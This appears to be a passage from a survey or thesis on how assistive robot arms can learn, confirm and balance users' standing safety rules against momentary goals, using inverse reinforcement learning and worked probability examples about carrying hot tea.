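Asking, unlike watching, relies on people to mention their rules, and they rarely mention the ones they take for granted. If the woman has always kept her sleeves away from the toaster, she may not think of this as a rule, and a general question such as "What should I be careful about?" will probably miss it. The injury reports behind ASIMOV describe how people really get hurt at home, so a designer could use them to write better questions about specific situations.

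She may also answer differently in the abstract than she would during the task, which is one of Newman's objections to collecting preferences away from the task. Ten centimetres may sound like enough distance until she sees a full mug that close to her leg. It can help to rehearse with cold water, so that she can watch the robot carry it and say whether she would accept the same movement with tea.

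The person may also tire, and by the thirtieth question she may be saying yes to everything. The robot should begin with the hazards that could hurt her most, and phrase questions so that an automatic "yes" gives the safer rule. "Shall I keep soup away from you too?" is better than "Is soup all right?" The robot would need to check these answers again later, or it could end up with a long list of restrictions she never wanted.

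For severe dangers, asking first still seems better, because a robot that only watches has to wait for the person to steer around the danger. If she forgets to mention a rule, her later behaviour can reveal it, as in Peng and colleagues' method.

### When to ask

Set-up is the best time to ask a person for rules about serious injury, because the robot isn't moving anything hot and a carer can help. But the person has to imagine situations that haven't happened yet, so the robot should keep the list short and ask about other rules when they become relevant.

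Just before a risky action, the robot can ask a concrete question. Suppose it is about to carry soup for the first time and estimates a 2 per cent chance that she would mind it crossing her lap. Crossing carries a penalty of 100 points if she minds, a detour carries a penalty of 2 and a question carries a penalty of 0.5. Going straight has an expected penalty of 2, the same as the detour. Asking first has an expected penalty of only 0.54, because the robot takes the detour only if she objects. With these penalties, the question is worth asking when the probability that she minds is between about 0.5 and 75 per cent. Above that, the robot should take the detour without asking. A robot that used entropy alone to decide whether to interrupt would not ask at 2 per cent.

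The robot has to ask before it picks up the bowl. If it waits until the hot soup is beside the person, she has to answer quickly. The robot should not treat silence as permission, because she may not have heard or may need time to speak.

After a near miss with a mug of tea, the person knows exactly what frightened her. The robot should first stop and put the mug down somewhere safe. It then needs to find out whether it broke a rule it already had or lacked the right rule. If it had the rule but its camera misjudged the distance, a stricter rule may not help. While shaken, she may say "never bring me tea again". The robot should obey at once, but ask on a calmer day whether she wants to keep that rule.

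### When a carer answers

A carer may know things that the woman doesn't mention, such as a patch of skin where she can't feel heat. A carer can also answer much faster if she finds speech difficult. But carers have their own interests. One who has to clean up the spills may say "no hot drinks", even though the woman would accept a small risk for a cup of tea. The word "me" also becomes ambiguous. If a carer helping her dress says "keep hot things away from me", the rule protects the carer, and only while the carer is there.

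The robot should therefore record who gave each rule, and treat a carer's answer as evidence about what the woman requires. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that her rule covers soup, and a carer who is right four times out of five says it doesn't, the probability falls only to 69 per cent. The robot should then keep soup away from her lap until she confirms what the carer said.

Letting a carer tighten any rule but loosen none would prevent some accidents, but a series of well-meant restrictions could leave the user with an arm that does very little for her. It might be better for a carer's restriction to take effect at once and for the robot then to ask the user to approve it, with a simple way to answer, such as a push of the joystick. If she can't understand the question or express a view, someone with the authority to decide for her has to answer. The robot can't work out from conversation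 who that is, so the people who set it up have to tell it.

The experiments by Dennler, Yuan, Peng and their colleagues don't test any of this. Their participants were students and other young adults who answered for themselves, and none of the three papers reports a trial with carers.

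## Telling the two kinds of objective apart and resolving conflicts between them

The woman at the table uses the joystick to steer her mug of tea around her lap. She may have a standing rule about hot liquid, she may only want to protect a letter lying on her knees this morning, or she may have steered wide by accident. The mug follows the same path in all three cases, so the robot can't tell them apart from the path alone. It needs to distinguish them because it should remember a rule for years, drop a wish about the letter when the task ends, and learn nothing from a clumsy movement.

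Most methods described so far avoid this attribution problem by assuming that one kind of objective is known. Kim and colleagues' constraint learner is given the reward for every task, and Genua and colleagues' goal inference works within limits set by a designer. A robot at home may be given neither the task rewards nor the limits.

### A model with two levels

A two-level model gives the user one standing objective, c, for all tasks and a new goal, g, for each task. Here g includes any wish that ends with the task, such as protecting the letter. If e_k is what the robot observes in task k, Bayes' rule gives

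P(c | e₁, …, e_K) ∝ P(c) · Π [ Σ P(g) · P(e_k | c, g) ].

The sum runs over the goals she might have had in one task, and the product runs over the tasks.

In the detour example, she goes around her lap with probability 0.953 if a penalty of 5 applies at that moment and 0.119 if it doesn't. Suppose the robot compares two explanations. Either the rule always holds, or each task brings an even chance that she has some passing reason to avoid her lap. Under the second explanation, the probability of a detour is halfway between the two figures, at 0.536. If the robot starts with equal odds, one detour raises its belief in the standing rule to

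0.953 / (0.953 + 0.536) = 0.64.

The same detour gave 0.89 earlier because the only alternative then was that she never minded.

| Observed | Belief in a standing rule |
|---|---|
| One detour | 64% |
| Three detours during one task | 67% |
| Detours in three separate tasks | 85% |
| Detours in three tasks, then a crossing in a fourth | 36% |

Three detours during one task add little evidence of a standing objective, because a momentary wish about the letter would explain all of them. The robot needs to see detours in six tasks before the probability of a standing objective passes 95 per cent.

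Observing more tasks helps less in ruling out clumsy control, because clumsy control also persists from one task to the next. If the joystick makes the short path awkward, as in the earlier example with three mode switches, she takes the detour 73 per cent of the time whatever is in the mug. Each detour with tea then multiplies the odds of a rule by only 1.3. Carrying cold water straight across multiplies the odds by 3.3, because with an awkward joystick she would usually have taken the detour with water too.

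The robot may also not know where she is taking the mug. Suppose she takes it to the stand one time in four and otherwise to the window sill, and the only sensible route to the sill goes around her lap. If the robot is comparing a standing rule with no rule, seeing the path alone raises its belief in the rule from 50 to 56 per cent. Once she puts the mug down on the stand, that belief rises to 89 per cent. The robot should therefore reinterpret a movement once it knows where the movement ended.

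### Preferences that carry over between tasks

Woodworth (2020), in *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, draws a similar distinction between local and global preferences while designing RobOTA, a robotic assistant for occupational therapy. His examples of global preferences include whether reminders bother the user while she is reading.

Woodworth starts from repeated inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Amin and colleagues. It assumes that a person's reward in each task is the sum of a task reward, which the robot knows, and a personal reward that is the same in every task. Whenever the robot does something clearly worse than the person would like, she demonstrates something better. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on how often she must do this.

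The robot is not guaranteed to learn the user's personal reward, because her tasks may never distinguish between two candidate rewards. This does no harm while her tasks stay the same, but the robot may make mistakes when a new kind of task arises, such as the first one involving soup. If the robot could choose the tasks and she cooperated, the number of tasks it needed would grow only with the logarithm of the precision required.

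Woodworth objects that a patient may not watch the robot closely enough to spot its mistakes, or know how to demonstrate something better. For example, a person learning an exercise can't show the robot how to teach it. His algorithm therefore only observes what the user does in various tasks. In his test, people chose from a menu of exercises to prevent repetitive strain injury, and a physical robot guided them through the exercises. The algorithm's predictions of some aspects of their behaviour improved with more sessions, and its estimate of their shared preferences stabilised after a few iterations. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and people's choices between exercises are weak evidence of how they treat a danger.

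A large enough task reward can also outweigh a personal reward added to it, just as it can outweigh any fixed penalty. *Assistive Gym* (2019), a simulator for robots that give physical care, adds the two rewards in this way. Its designers supply a set of preferences that apply across tasks, each with a weight and a switch that turns it on or off for a given task. The switch is useful for standing objectives because a rule about spilling, for example, is irrelevant to a task without liquid.

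Testing with simulated users can obscure how much evidence a method needs. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024), a simulated user with the same preferences across tasks answered 5,000 questions for each combination of task and user type, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each one. A real user could not answer 5,000 questions for even one task, and she would reasonably expect the robot to apply her answers to the next task.

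### Two levels within one task

People can also share a broad plan but differ in the details. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) had 20 people assemble an IKEA bookcase with 17 parts and 32 connections, without telling them what order to use. Eighteen finished. The researchers grouped consecutive connections that needed the same parts into "events", such as attaching all the shelves.

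The program first clustered people by the order of their events, which gave three main groups. Within each event, it clustered them again by the order in which they needed the parts. For example, some people attached every shelf on one side before starting on the other, while others attached both sides of each shelf at once. To help a new person, the program used Bayes' rule to infer their broad group, then their detailed one, and predicted which part to bring next.

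Nemlekar and colleagues tested the predictions on each participant in turn, after learning the groups from the other 17. The predictions were 69.3 per cent accurate with clustering by individual connections, 79.6 per cent with clustering by events, and 82.0 per cent with clustering at both levels, so most of the gain came from describing the broad plan well. In a simpler online assembly game, 52 people took an average of 55.8 seconds with help and 66.9 seconds without it.

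Both levels here belong to a single task. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest that a person's preferences could carry over to a different bookcase, but they didn't test this. Their method also made mistakes with people who fitted none of the groups. A user with an unusual safety need, such as a leg that can't feel heat, may not fit any group either, so a robot should not infer her safety rules from what similar people do.

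### Learning at two speeds

*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what a robot can learn in advance from what it must learn during the task. In the paper's task, a person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person corrects the placement if it is wrong. After one correction, the robot might learn that the person wants blue dishes on the bottom shelf.

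BLR-HAC first trains a transformer, a large neural network, on simulated people with many different preferences. The transformer outputs the starting weights of a much smaller linear model. Only the small model changes during the task. Each correction shifts its weights towards the placement the person chose and away from those the model had predicted.

In simulation, BLR-HAC made better first guesses than a small model without this preparation. It performed about as well as a transformer that kept learning during the task, using a fraction of the computation. This held whether preferences stayed the same or drifted. According to Newman's thesis, the small model had still not caught up after 20 episodes in the longer tasks.

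The fast part of BLR-HAC fits the latest corrections, whether they reflect a lasting preference or a whim. That is fine for dishes, where the next correction can undo a mistake. With hot tea, the robot shouldn't weaken a standing rule because of one contradictory correction. It could use fast updates for the momentary goal, but require evidence from several tasks or a direct answer from the person before loosening a safety rule.

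### Habits and rules

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes GAP, a system that watches a user for weeks and can then predict her goals before she starts on them. A language model sorts her logged actions by goal, such as making a cereal breakfast. For each goal, GAP learns the steps she usually takes and their timing. It tracks her current goal with a particle filter, as Fu and colleagues' system does, and uses a transformer to predict her next goals from her past routine.

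Earlier researchers tested such systems on recordings, in which the user can't respond to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead simulated three households in which the user did respond, and ran two versions of the simulation. In one, a language model playing the user could accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object to where it was needed. In the other, a scripted user followed the original routine and worked around any misplaced objects. The table shows how many actions the robot saved the user, minus those she needed to undo its mistakes, as a percentage of her original actions.

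| | User played by a language model | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO (2023) | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK (2025) | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| A robot that knows the user's next moves | 44.4% | 51.3% |

No real users took part in the tests. With a language model playing the user, STREAK created about 1.6 extra actions for every action in the original routine, although it had scored better than SLaTe-PRO on recordings. STREAK kept retraining on records that included its own mistakes, which created a feedback loop. GAP was more careful, partly because it learned which placements the user tended to undo. The researchers tried to break such a loop by leaving out robot actions that the user had rejected, but the saving then fell by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user. They suspect that the remaining data looked less like what the robot encountered in use.

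A habit may last as long as a rule without being a requirement. If the woman has tea at eight every morning, she probably won't mind having it at nine, but she would mind very much if the robot carried it over her lap. The robot has to look at what she gives up to keep to each one, or ask her, because it can't tell a habit from a rule by how often each occurs.

Robots also need to weigh old evidence differently for habits and rules. GAP gives recent observations more weight so it can follow a changing routine. If a robot discounted evidence by 10 per cent a day, evidence from a month ago would keep only 4 per cent of its weight. That would work for learning what the user likes for breakfast, but if the user had soup only once a month, the evidence for a rule about soup would lose nearly all its weight between servings.

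### When a standing objective changes

Standing objectives sometimes change. A user may lose feeling in her legs, or get a lap tray that makes the old rule unnecessary. She may also still be learning what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models such a person, and warns that a robot will infer the wrong preferences if it assumes she already acts on her own perfectly. For instance, she may keep every mug far away in her first week with the arm because she doesn't know how steady the gripper is.

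The two-level model can allow for this by giving c a small chance of changing over time. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure of a rule, and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that the rule lapses. After a year without further evidence, its confidence should have fallen to about 88 per cent. That is a reason to ask her again, but the robot should keep to the rule until she answers.

The robot should have strong evidence before it loosens a safety rule, because loosening one by mistake can injure the person. It can tighten a rule on weak evidence and ask later, since a mistake of that kind usually just delays the person.

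### The hot mug heads for her lap

After months of detours, the woman steers a hot mug towards her lap. The robot might consider four explanations. The starting beliefs below are invented, and the 1 per cent is the slip rate from the earlier example.

| Explanation | Belief before | Probability that she steers across | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule holds and this is a slip | 95% | 1% | 18% |
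| The rule holds but she wants an exception today | 2% | 88% | 33% |
| The rule has changed | 2% | 88% | 33% |
| She never had the rule | 1% | 88% | 16% |

While the mug is in the air, the robot only needs to know whether she means to cross, not which of the four applies. Whether she wants an exception, has changed the rule or never had it affects only later deliveries, so that question can wait until the mug is on the stand.

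The robot could do what she asks. She knows things it hasn't detected, such as that the mug has gone cold or that she has put a tray across her knees. She is also entitled to make choices that others consider unsafe, a principle disability advocates call the "dignity of risk". People who can use their arms carry tea over their own laps every day without asking permission.

But obeying a slip doesn't respect her choice. If crossing her lap against her wishes loses 100 points, an 18 per cent chance of a slip gives obedience an expected loss of 18, while a short pause might lose 2. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes simulations by Milli and colleagues that support this caution. When the simulated person didn't act rationally, a robot did better to follow its estimate of what she wanted than to obey her literally.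 This depends on a good estimate, and a robot that hasn't noticed the tray would be confident in a wrong one.

Slowing down gives her time to correct a mistake and gives the robot more evidence. Suppose a slip lasts another second one time in five, and a deliberate push 19 times in 20. If she is still pushing after a second, the chance that the push was a slip falls from 18 to 4 per cent. This wouldn't work for someone whose muscle spasms can hold the stick in place, so the robot would need a different signal, such as a word or a separate switch.

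Asking is more reliable, provided the robot stops before the mug reaches her lap. At that point it only needs to ask, "Do you want the hot tea to go over your lap?" Once the mug is down, it can ask, "Was that just for today, or from now on?" and use her answer to decide whether to change the standing objective. But if it asks every time she makes an exception, it will become a nuisance.

Refusing is easiest to justify when the user has no right to waive the limit. She can't waive the manufacturer's maximum speed, for example, or accept risks on behalf of a grandchild sitting on her lap. Refusing is much harder to justify when the only obstacle is her own earlier rule and she has confirmed that she wants to cross. A robot that still refused would be putting its record of her past wishes above her current ones, which conflicts with Newman's requirement that an assistive robot be subordinate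 in its goals.

However, she may have made the rule because she knows that she takes chances when she is tired. The robot could ask during set-up how firmly it should hold her to each rule. For one rule she might want a single confirmation to be enough, and for another she might want the robot to wait a minute and ask again.

### Priorities and trust

Bhat and Shi tested whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities. University of Michigan students played a game in which a soldier searched 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a robot recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, but the soldier lost 5 points of health if he met a gunman without it. Players had to protect the soldier's health and save time, and each decided how much weight to give each aim.

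Every participant played with three versions of the recommending robot. The first assumed that the player shared its fixed priorities. The second learned the player's priorities by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third learned the player's priorities and adopted them. For 30 participants, the learning started from an informed prior based on earlier players. For another 24, it started with every weighting equally likely.

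| | Fixed priorities | Learned, but kept its own | Learned and adopted the player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed prior: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed prior: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed prior: willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| No informed prior: average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No informed prior: advice followed | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
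| No informed prior: willingness to rely on it | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |

When the robot had no informed prior, adopting the player's priorities significantly raised all three measures and lowered frustration. When it had an informed prior, adopting them made no significant difference to trust, and people were significantly less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive robot's small changes may have made it harder to predict. Team performance did not differ significantly between the robots in either group.

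The woman's robot may therefore gain little by adjusting constantly if it starts with a good idea of what she wants. For a safety rule in particular, she needs to know exactly what the arm will do.

The study also used a model of trust that affects how a robot should interpret agreement. A player accepts advice with probability

t + (1 − t) · q,

where t is her trust and q is the probability that she would have chosen the same action herself. Suppose t is 0.7. If the advice suits her priorities, with q at 0.9, she accepts it 97 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, with q at 0.1, she still accepts it 73 per cent of the time. Accepting therefore multiplies the odds that it suits her by only 1.3, whereas rejecting it divides them by 9. The more she trusts the robot, the less it learns when she goes along with it.

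Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a similar model to simulate missions with different levels of danger. Trust stayed high in low-danger missions even if the robot and the person had different priorities, but in high-danger missions a mismatch destroyed trust. Their user study reports on the same 24 people who played without an informed prior.

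In one simulated case, trust was low even though the robot and the person were equally and extremely cautious, because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. At sites without a gunman, using the armoured robot seemed a waste of time. The woman could come to see her own rule in the same way, because every detour delays her by two seconds and she never sees the scald it prevented. The robot might help by occasionally reminding her of the reason for the rule.

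Bhat and colleagues suggest that robots may do best with priorities somewhere between their own and the user's, especially if the user is extremely cautious. That may be sensible for a team on a mission, but it is a poor principle for an assistive arm, because the user is the one at risk. The game also let saved time make up for any loss of health, so it can't show how people react when a robot breaks a rule they consider absolute.

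### Offering a safe alternative

Often the robot can avoid both obeying and refusing by proposing something close to what the user asked for. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, present a method for this called SALT. An ordinary safety filter makes the smallest change to a movement that keeps it safe. SALT makes the smallest change to the goal. If the user requests goal g_H in situation s, the robot proposes

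the goal g that minimises d(g, g_H), subject to V(s; g) ≤ 0.

Here d measures how different two goals are for the user's purposes. A neural network learns V in advance to predict whether the robot would reach a goal without failing on the way, and V is negative only if it would. In terms of the two-level model, SALT keeps the standing safety objective fixed and looks for a nearby momentary goal that satisfies it.

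Jeong and colleagues tested SALT on a simulated arm that had to lift a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. An attempt failed if the gripper closed without holding the object. They compared SALT with an ensemble monitor, which trains five versions of the robot's policy and raises an alarm when their actions differ. SALT was right in 74 per cent of cases and the ensemble in 62 per cent.

The types of error matter more when a robot is carrying hot tea. From the reported rates, SALT missed nearly half of the attempts that were going to fail, compared with about one in six for the ensemble. SALT raised a false alarm in about 18 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with about half for the ensemble. SALT is therefore less of a nuisance, but a robot carrying something hot would need a stricter threshold than V ≤ 0.

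Whether an alternative is good depends on why the user made the request. Someone who wants to drink soup may accept a bowl of another colour instead of the red one they asked for, but someone sorting dishes by colour won't. Jeong and colleagues asked 20 people from their universities' laboratories which substitutes they would accept for each purpose. When SALT used GPT-4o, or a model trained on simulated preferences, to measure similarity, its choices matched people's answers 70 to 100 per cent of the time. These figures include cases where the original request was safe and SALT did not change it. Measuring similarity by the distance between objects worked much worse.

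For the woman's tea, the closest alternative is probably the same mug by a longer route, and the next closest is the same tea in a cup with a lid. Cold water is safe too, but it isn't what she wants. The robot should make it easy to turn down every suggestion. When people wanted the red mug for soup, 35 per cent would accept neither of the other objects. If she rejects both the longer route and the lid, the robot still has to decide whether to carry the open mug over her lap, but her request is then very unlikely to be a slip of the joystick.

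## Where inverse reinforcement learning misreads people

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on a model of how a person makes choices. If that model is wrong, the robot can watch the person for months and become increasingly confident in a false conclusion.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Some ambiguity in IRL is harmless. For instance, doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which path is best for her. Other ambiguities disappear once the robot has watched her in enough different tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more watching can't remove, which arises when the robot knows neither what she wants nor how well she turns her wants into actions.

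A planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The noisily rational model is one of many planners. Each of the table's four rows combines a reward function with a planner, and each combination explains why the person in the detour example takes the long way round with the tea.

| What she values | How she chooses | Probability of the detour | What a helpful robot should do |
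|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths, and no tea over her lap | Usually the better path | 0.953 | Take the detour |
| Long paths, and tea over her lap | Usually the worse path | 0.953 | Carry the tea over her lap |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine | 1 | Anything |
| Doing exactly what she does | Always the best action | 1 | Copy her |

The second row reverses every reward in the first and also reverses how she chooses, so the two rows predict the same behaviour in every task. Observing more detours cannot show which is correct, although they require opposite behaviour from the robot. The last two rows fit the detours slightly better than the sensible explanation does.

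Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If the robot assumes nothing about the person's planner, then whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its regret (the value lost by acting on the wrong objective) is at least half the largest regret possible.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference doesn't help here. A program for the third row only has to describe what she does, so it is shorter than one for the first row, which has to describe her wants, tiredness, forgetfulness and tremor. The program for the second row differs from the first row's by just two minus signs. The argument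 is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

A commenter on a post by Armstrong about the same result objected that modest assumptions rule out such explanations. As an example, the commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Anyone who accepts this as evidence that people usually act in their own interest can discard the second and third rows. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but said that very many would remain, some of them simpler than the right one. He added that he wanted to make IRL work, not abandon it.

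I think the commenter's reply is largely right for an assistive arm. The robot needs only a few rules about heat and distance and an estimate of which of three objects the woman wants, not a complete account of her values. Designers already assume that she tends to choose what is better for her, and she can also tell the robot what she wants. Her words are behaviour too, so interpreting them requires assuming that she means what she says, but few people would dispute that assumption.

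### A slightly wrong model of the user

The assumption that a person usually chooses well does not specify how well. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) mathematically analysed the most common models of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, and concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions, so some error is likely in practice.

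If the woman crosses her lap in one delivery out of ten, maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1 gives a penalty of 4.2. But if her tremor makes her choices less reliable and β is 0.2, the same behaviour implies a penalty of 13. A robot that assumes β = 1 would then carry the tea across her lap when the detour added 5 units, although she would accept a detour of up to 13.

She can help the robot correct this by steering in more varied tasks. If the next detour adds 6 units instead of 2, she should take it 14 per cent of the time under the first explanation and 80 per cent under the second. A few such deliveries would show which is closer. They help only if the noisily rational formula has the right form and the robot's only mistake is its value for β. If she takes more care with full mugs than with half-empty ones, no single β will fit.

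### Options the user never had

The robot in the detour example also assumed that she could have steered the mug over her lap. If the joystick's mode made that path impossible, she would take the detour with probability 1 whether or not she minds hot tea over her lap, so the robot's belief in the penalty should stay at 0.5. A robot that wrongly includes the short path among her options would still reach 0.89.

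A person's choice set is the set of actions she could have taken. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) shows that a robot that assumes the wrong choice set can learn the opposite of what she wants. In the paper's example, a user wants the arm to carry coffee upright, but the best she can manage with the joystick is to spill three quarters of it. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright may infer that she wants to spill the coffee.

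Suppose she spills three quarters of the coffee, and the robot assumes she could have spilled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. The robot considers two equally likely objectives, to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. Under each, the scores for spilling none and spilling all differ by 1 point. With β = 5, her demonstration raises the probability the robot assigns to her wanting to spill coffee from 50 to 92 per cent. If the robot knows that her only options were to spill three quarters or all of it, it instead assigns a 78 per cent probability to her wanting to spill as little as possible.

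A robot will never know a person's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate it. They analyse a user who always picks the best option she has. A robot that overestimates her options becomes too confident, and in the worst case becomes certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates them stays too uncertain. In the worst case, it considers only the path she took and learns nothing, because that path is then the best available under every reward function.

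The robot can't count on a person to demonstrate everything she can do, because she is trying to do the task well. Suppose she can either tilt a mug or flip it over. With β = 5, the chance that she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

Jonnavittula and Losey's method therefore starts from the paths she has shown and generates others that should be no harder for her. Some are her own paths with small slips added, while others are similar paths that need less joystick input or that she could produce by holding the stick steadier. In the coffee example, these easier paths spill more than her demonstration did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

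In a user study, 10 Virginia Tech students, aged 22 on average, used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint robot arm. They did three tasks, each of which prevented them from showing what they wanted. In the first, the arm had to turn around an obstacle to reach a waste bin, but students could control only the gripper's position. In the second, they stacked a marker while the program added noise to the arm's movement. In the third, they carried coffee, but moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup.

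After three to five demonstrations per task, standard Bayesian IRL learned to repeat the students' flawed movements. The new method estimated their objectives more accurately and acted with less regret than either Bayesian IRL or a method that used only noisy versions of the demonstrations. Students also rated it significantly higher, and one called it "the only one I would trust". The students' limits were artificial and identical, whereas two people with the same diagnosis may be able to do quite different things with a joystick. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the method's settings need tuning, possibly for each environment.

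A robot that underestimates her options can fail to learn a safety rule. Suppose she could easily have taken the tea over her lap, but the robot compares her detour only with less steady versions of that detour. If all of them stay clear of her lap, the robot learns nothing about the rule from months of her careful steering. Jonnavittula and Losey call this error risk-averse because the robot stays uncertain. Whether the error is safe for her depends on what the robot does while uncertain. If it defaults to the shortest path, it will carry the tea over her lap.

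The robot can often avoid guessing, because it knows which mode the joystick is in and can calculate which paths that mode allows. It knows less about what her hand can do. Suppose it assumes an even chance that she can't steer the short path at all. One detour then raises its belief in the penalty from 50 to 64 per cent, but further detours never raise it above about 65, because they also suggest that she can't take the short path. As with the awkward joystick, seeing her carry cold water straight across would show that she can.

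### Users who are still finding out what they want

The noisily rational model treats a mistake as a slip by someone who knows her own preferences. But a new user of a robotic arm may not know yet whether she prefers it to hold a glass by the side or the rim while she drinks.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies such users with a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average value she doesn't know. In each round she suggests an option, the robot picks either that option or a different one, and she finds out how good the robot's pick was. The robot sees her suggestions but not the results.

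If a person already knows which option she likes best and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can do well by always choosing her most frequent suggestion. Its total expected regret then stays finite however long they continue. If she is still learning what she likes, the same strategy can leave them both stuck with a poor option forever.

For example, suppose she knows that the side grip has a value of 0.5. The rim grip gives a good sip, worth 1, four times out of five and a bad one, worth 0, otherwise. She tries the rim grip once. If that sip goes badly, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and she always picks whatever has worked best so far, she never tries the rim again. The robot sees her ask for the side grip every time and makes it the default, so she loses an average of 0.3 per sip.

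The paper proves that a robot can prevent this if the option the person suggests most often is the one with the best results so far. The robot has to make her try every option occasionally, less often over time, and otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion. In a simulated version where the robot had to choose between acting and letting the person act, the robot's best strategy was to explore for her first, then watch what she chose, and finally use what it had learned.

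A person who learns well alone isn't always the easiest to help. Suppose someone keeps an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. Alone she does poorly, because she abandons even the best option whenever it gives a bad result. But if every result is either good or bad, the robot can tell from her next suggestion exactly how the last one went. It can then match the best strategy available to someone who sees every result directly.

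A real robot arm should offer the rim grip instead of imposing it, since overriding her request would take away control she values. It should explore her safety limits only in a rehearsal with cold water.

### When the robot and the user picture the task differently

A user may know exactly what she wants but think of the task in terms that the robot lacks. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) gives the example of an assistive robot that moves a cup to within inches of its user's face because it doesn't represent personal space, though it may account for the movement's efficiency and the cup's orientation.

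A robot that lacks a concept can mistake an absolute rule for a mild preference. Suppose the woman carries ten mugs of hot tea around her lap and ten mugs of cold water across it, but the robot doesn't record temperature. It sees only that half of the mugs go around. Maximum-entropy IRL fits this with a penalty of 2 for crossing her lap, because both paths then total −5 and she should choose each half the time. When carrying hot tea, the robot would be indifferent between the paths. If the detour were slightly longer, it would carry the tea over her lap every time.

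In Bobu's remedy, the robot estimates how well the features it knows can explain the person's behaviour, and the person teaches it missing features directly, with input designed for that purpose. In the example, the robot predicts her route no better than chance, which suggests that it lacks a feature. A strong tremor could also make her choices look random, so the robot should ask her before it concludes that a feature is missing.

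Conversely, the robot may represent something that the person hasn't noticed. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants coffee from a bakery inside a courtyard. The only way in is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

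Rane and colleagues therefore infer her reward R together with T̃, her picture of how the world works:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

The test used three grid worlds where some blocks had passages that a simulated person might overlook. In the hardest case, the person could reach their preferred goal without using a passage in only one of the three worlds. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the person preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred the correct one. One hundred participants watched the same routes and judged whether the person had noticed the passages and which goal they preferred. Their judgements matched the joint method's inferences much more closely than those of standard IRL.

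Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward the robot can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the task. It is proportional to

γ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. This expression is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99. The limit also grows with the largest reward and with the difference between the real task and the person's picture of it.

The woman at the table may be steering the mug around the pill box because she doesn't know that the arm can lift it over. Standard IRL would infer that she wants to protect the pills. The joint method would consider both explanations, and the robot could find out which is right by showing her the movement with an empty mug. But the designer still has to list the ways she might misunderstand the task, and the grid worlds included only one such misunderstanding.

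### When the user misjudges the robot

A person's request also depends on what she expects the robot to do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that much misalignment comes from users' mistaken expectations about the robot. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, and the user never thought to rule them out. The user also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the top. The robot can't climb ladders, but the suggested plan still contains useful information about what the user wants.

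The robot lists everything that would be true if the plan succeeded in the world as the user sees it: the tea is made, the leaves are good, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The goal must include the tea, because the user asked for it, and may include any of the other three facts, which leaves eight possible goals. If the robot can reach the good leaves another way and can move the ladder into place, it only needs to ask whether climbing the ladder was part of the goal.

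According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, asking "Is that all you want?" would not work because people leave out whatever they can't imagine going wrong. Nobody specifies, for example, that tea should contain water. Their method depends on knowing what the user believes about the robot. They evaluated the method's computation but did not test how people respond to its questions.

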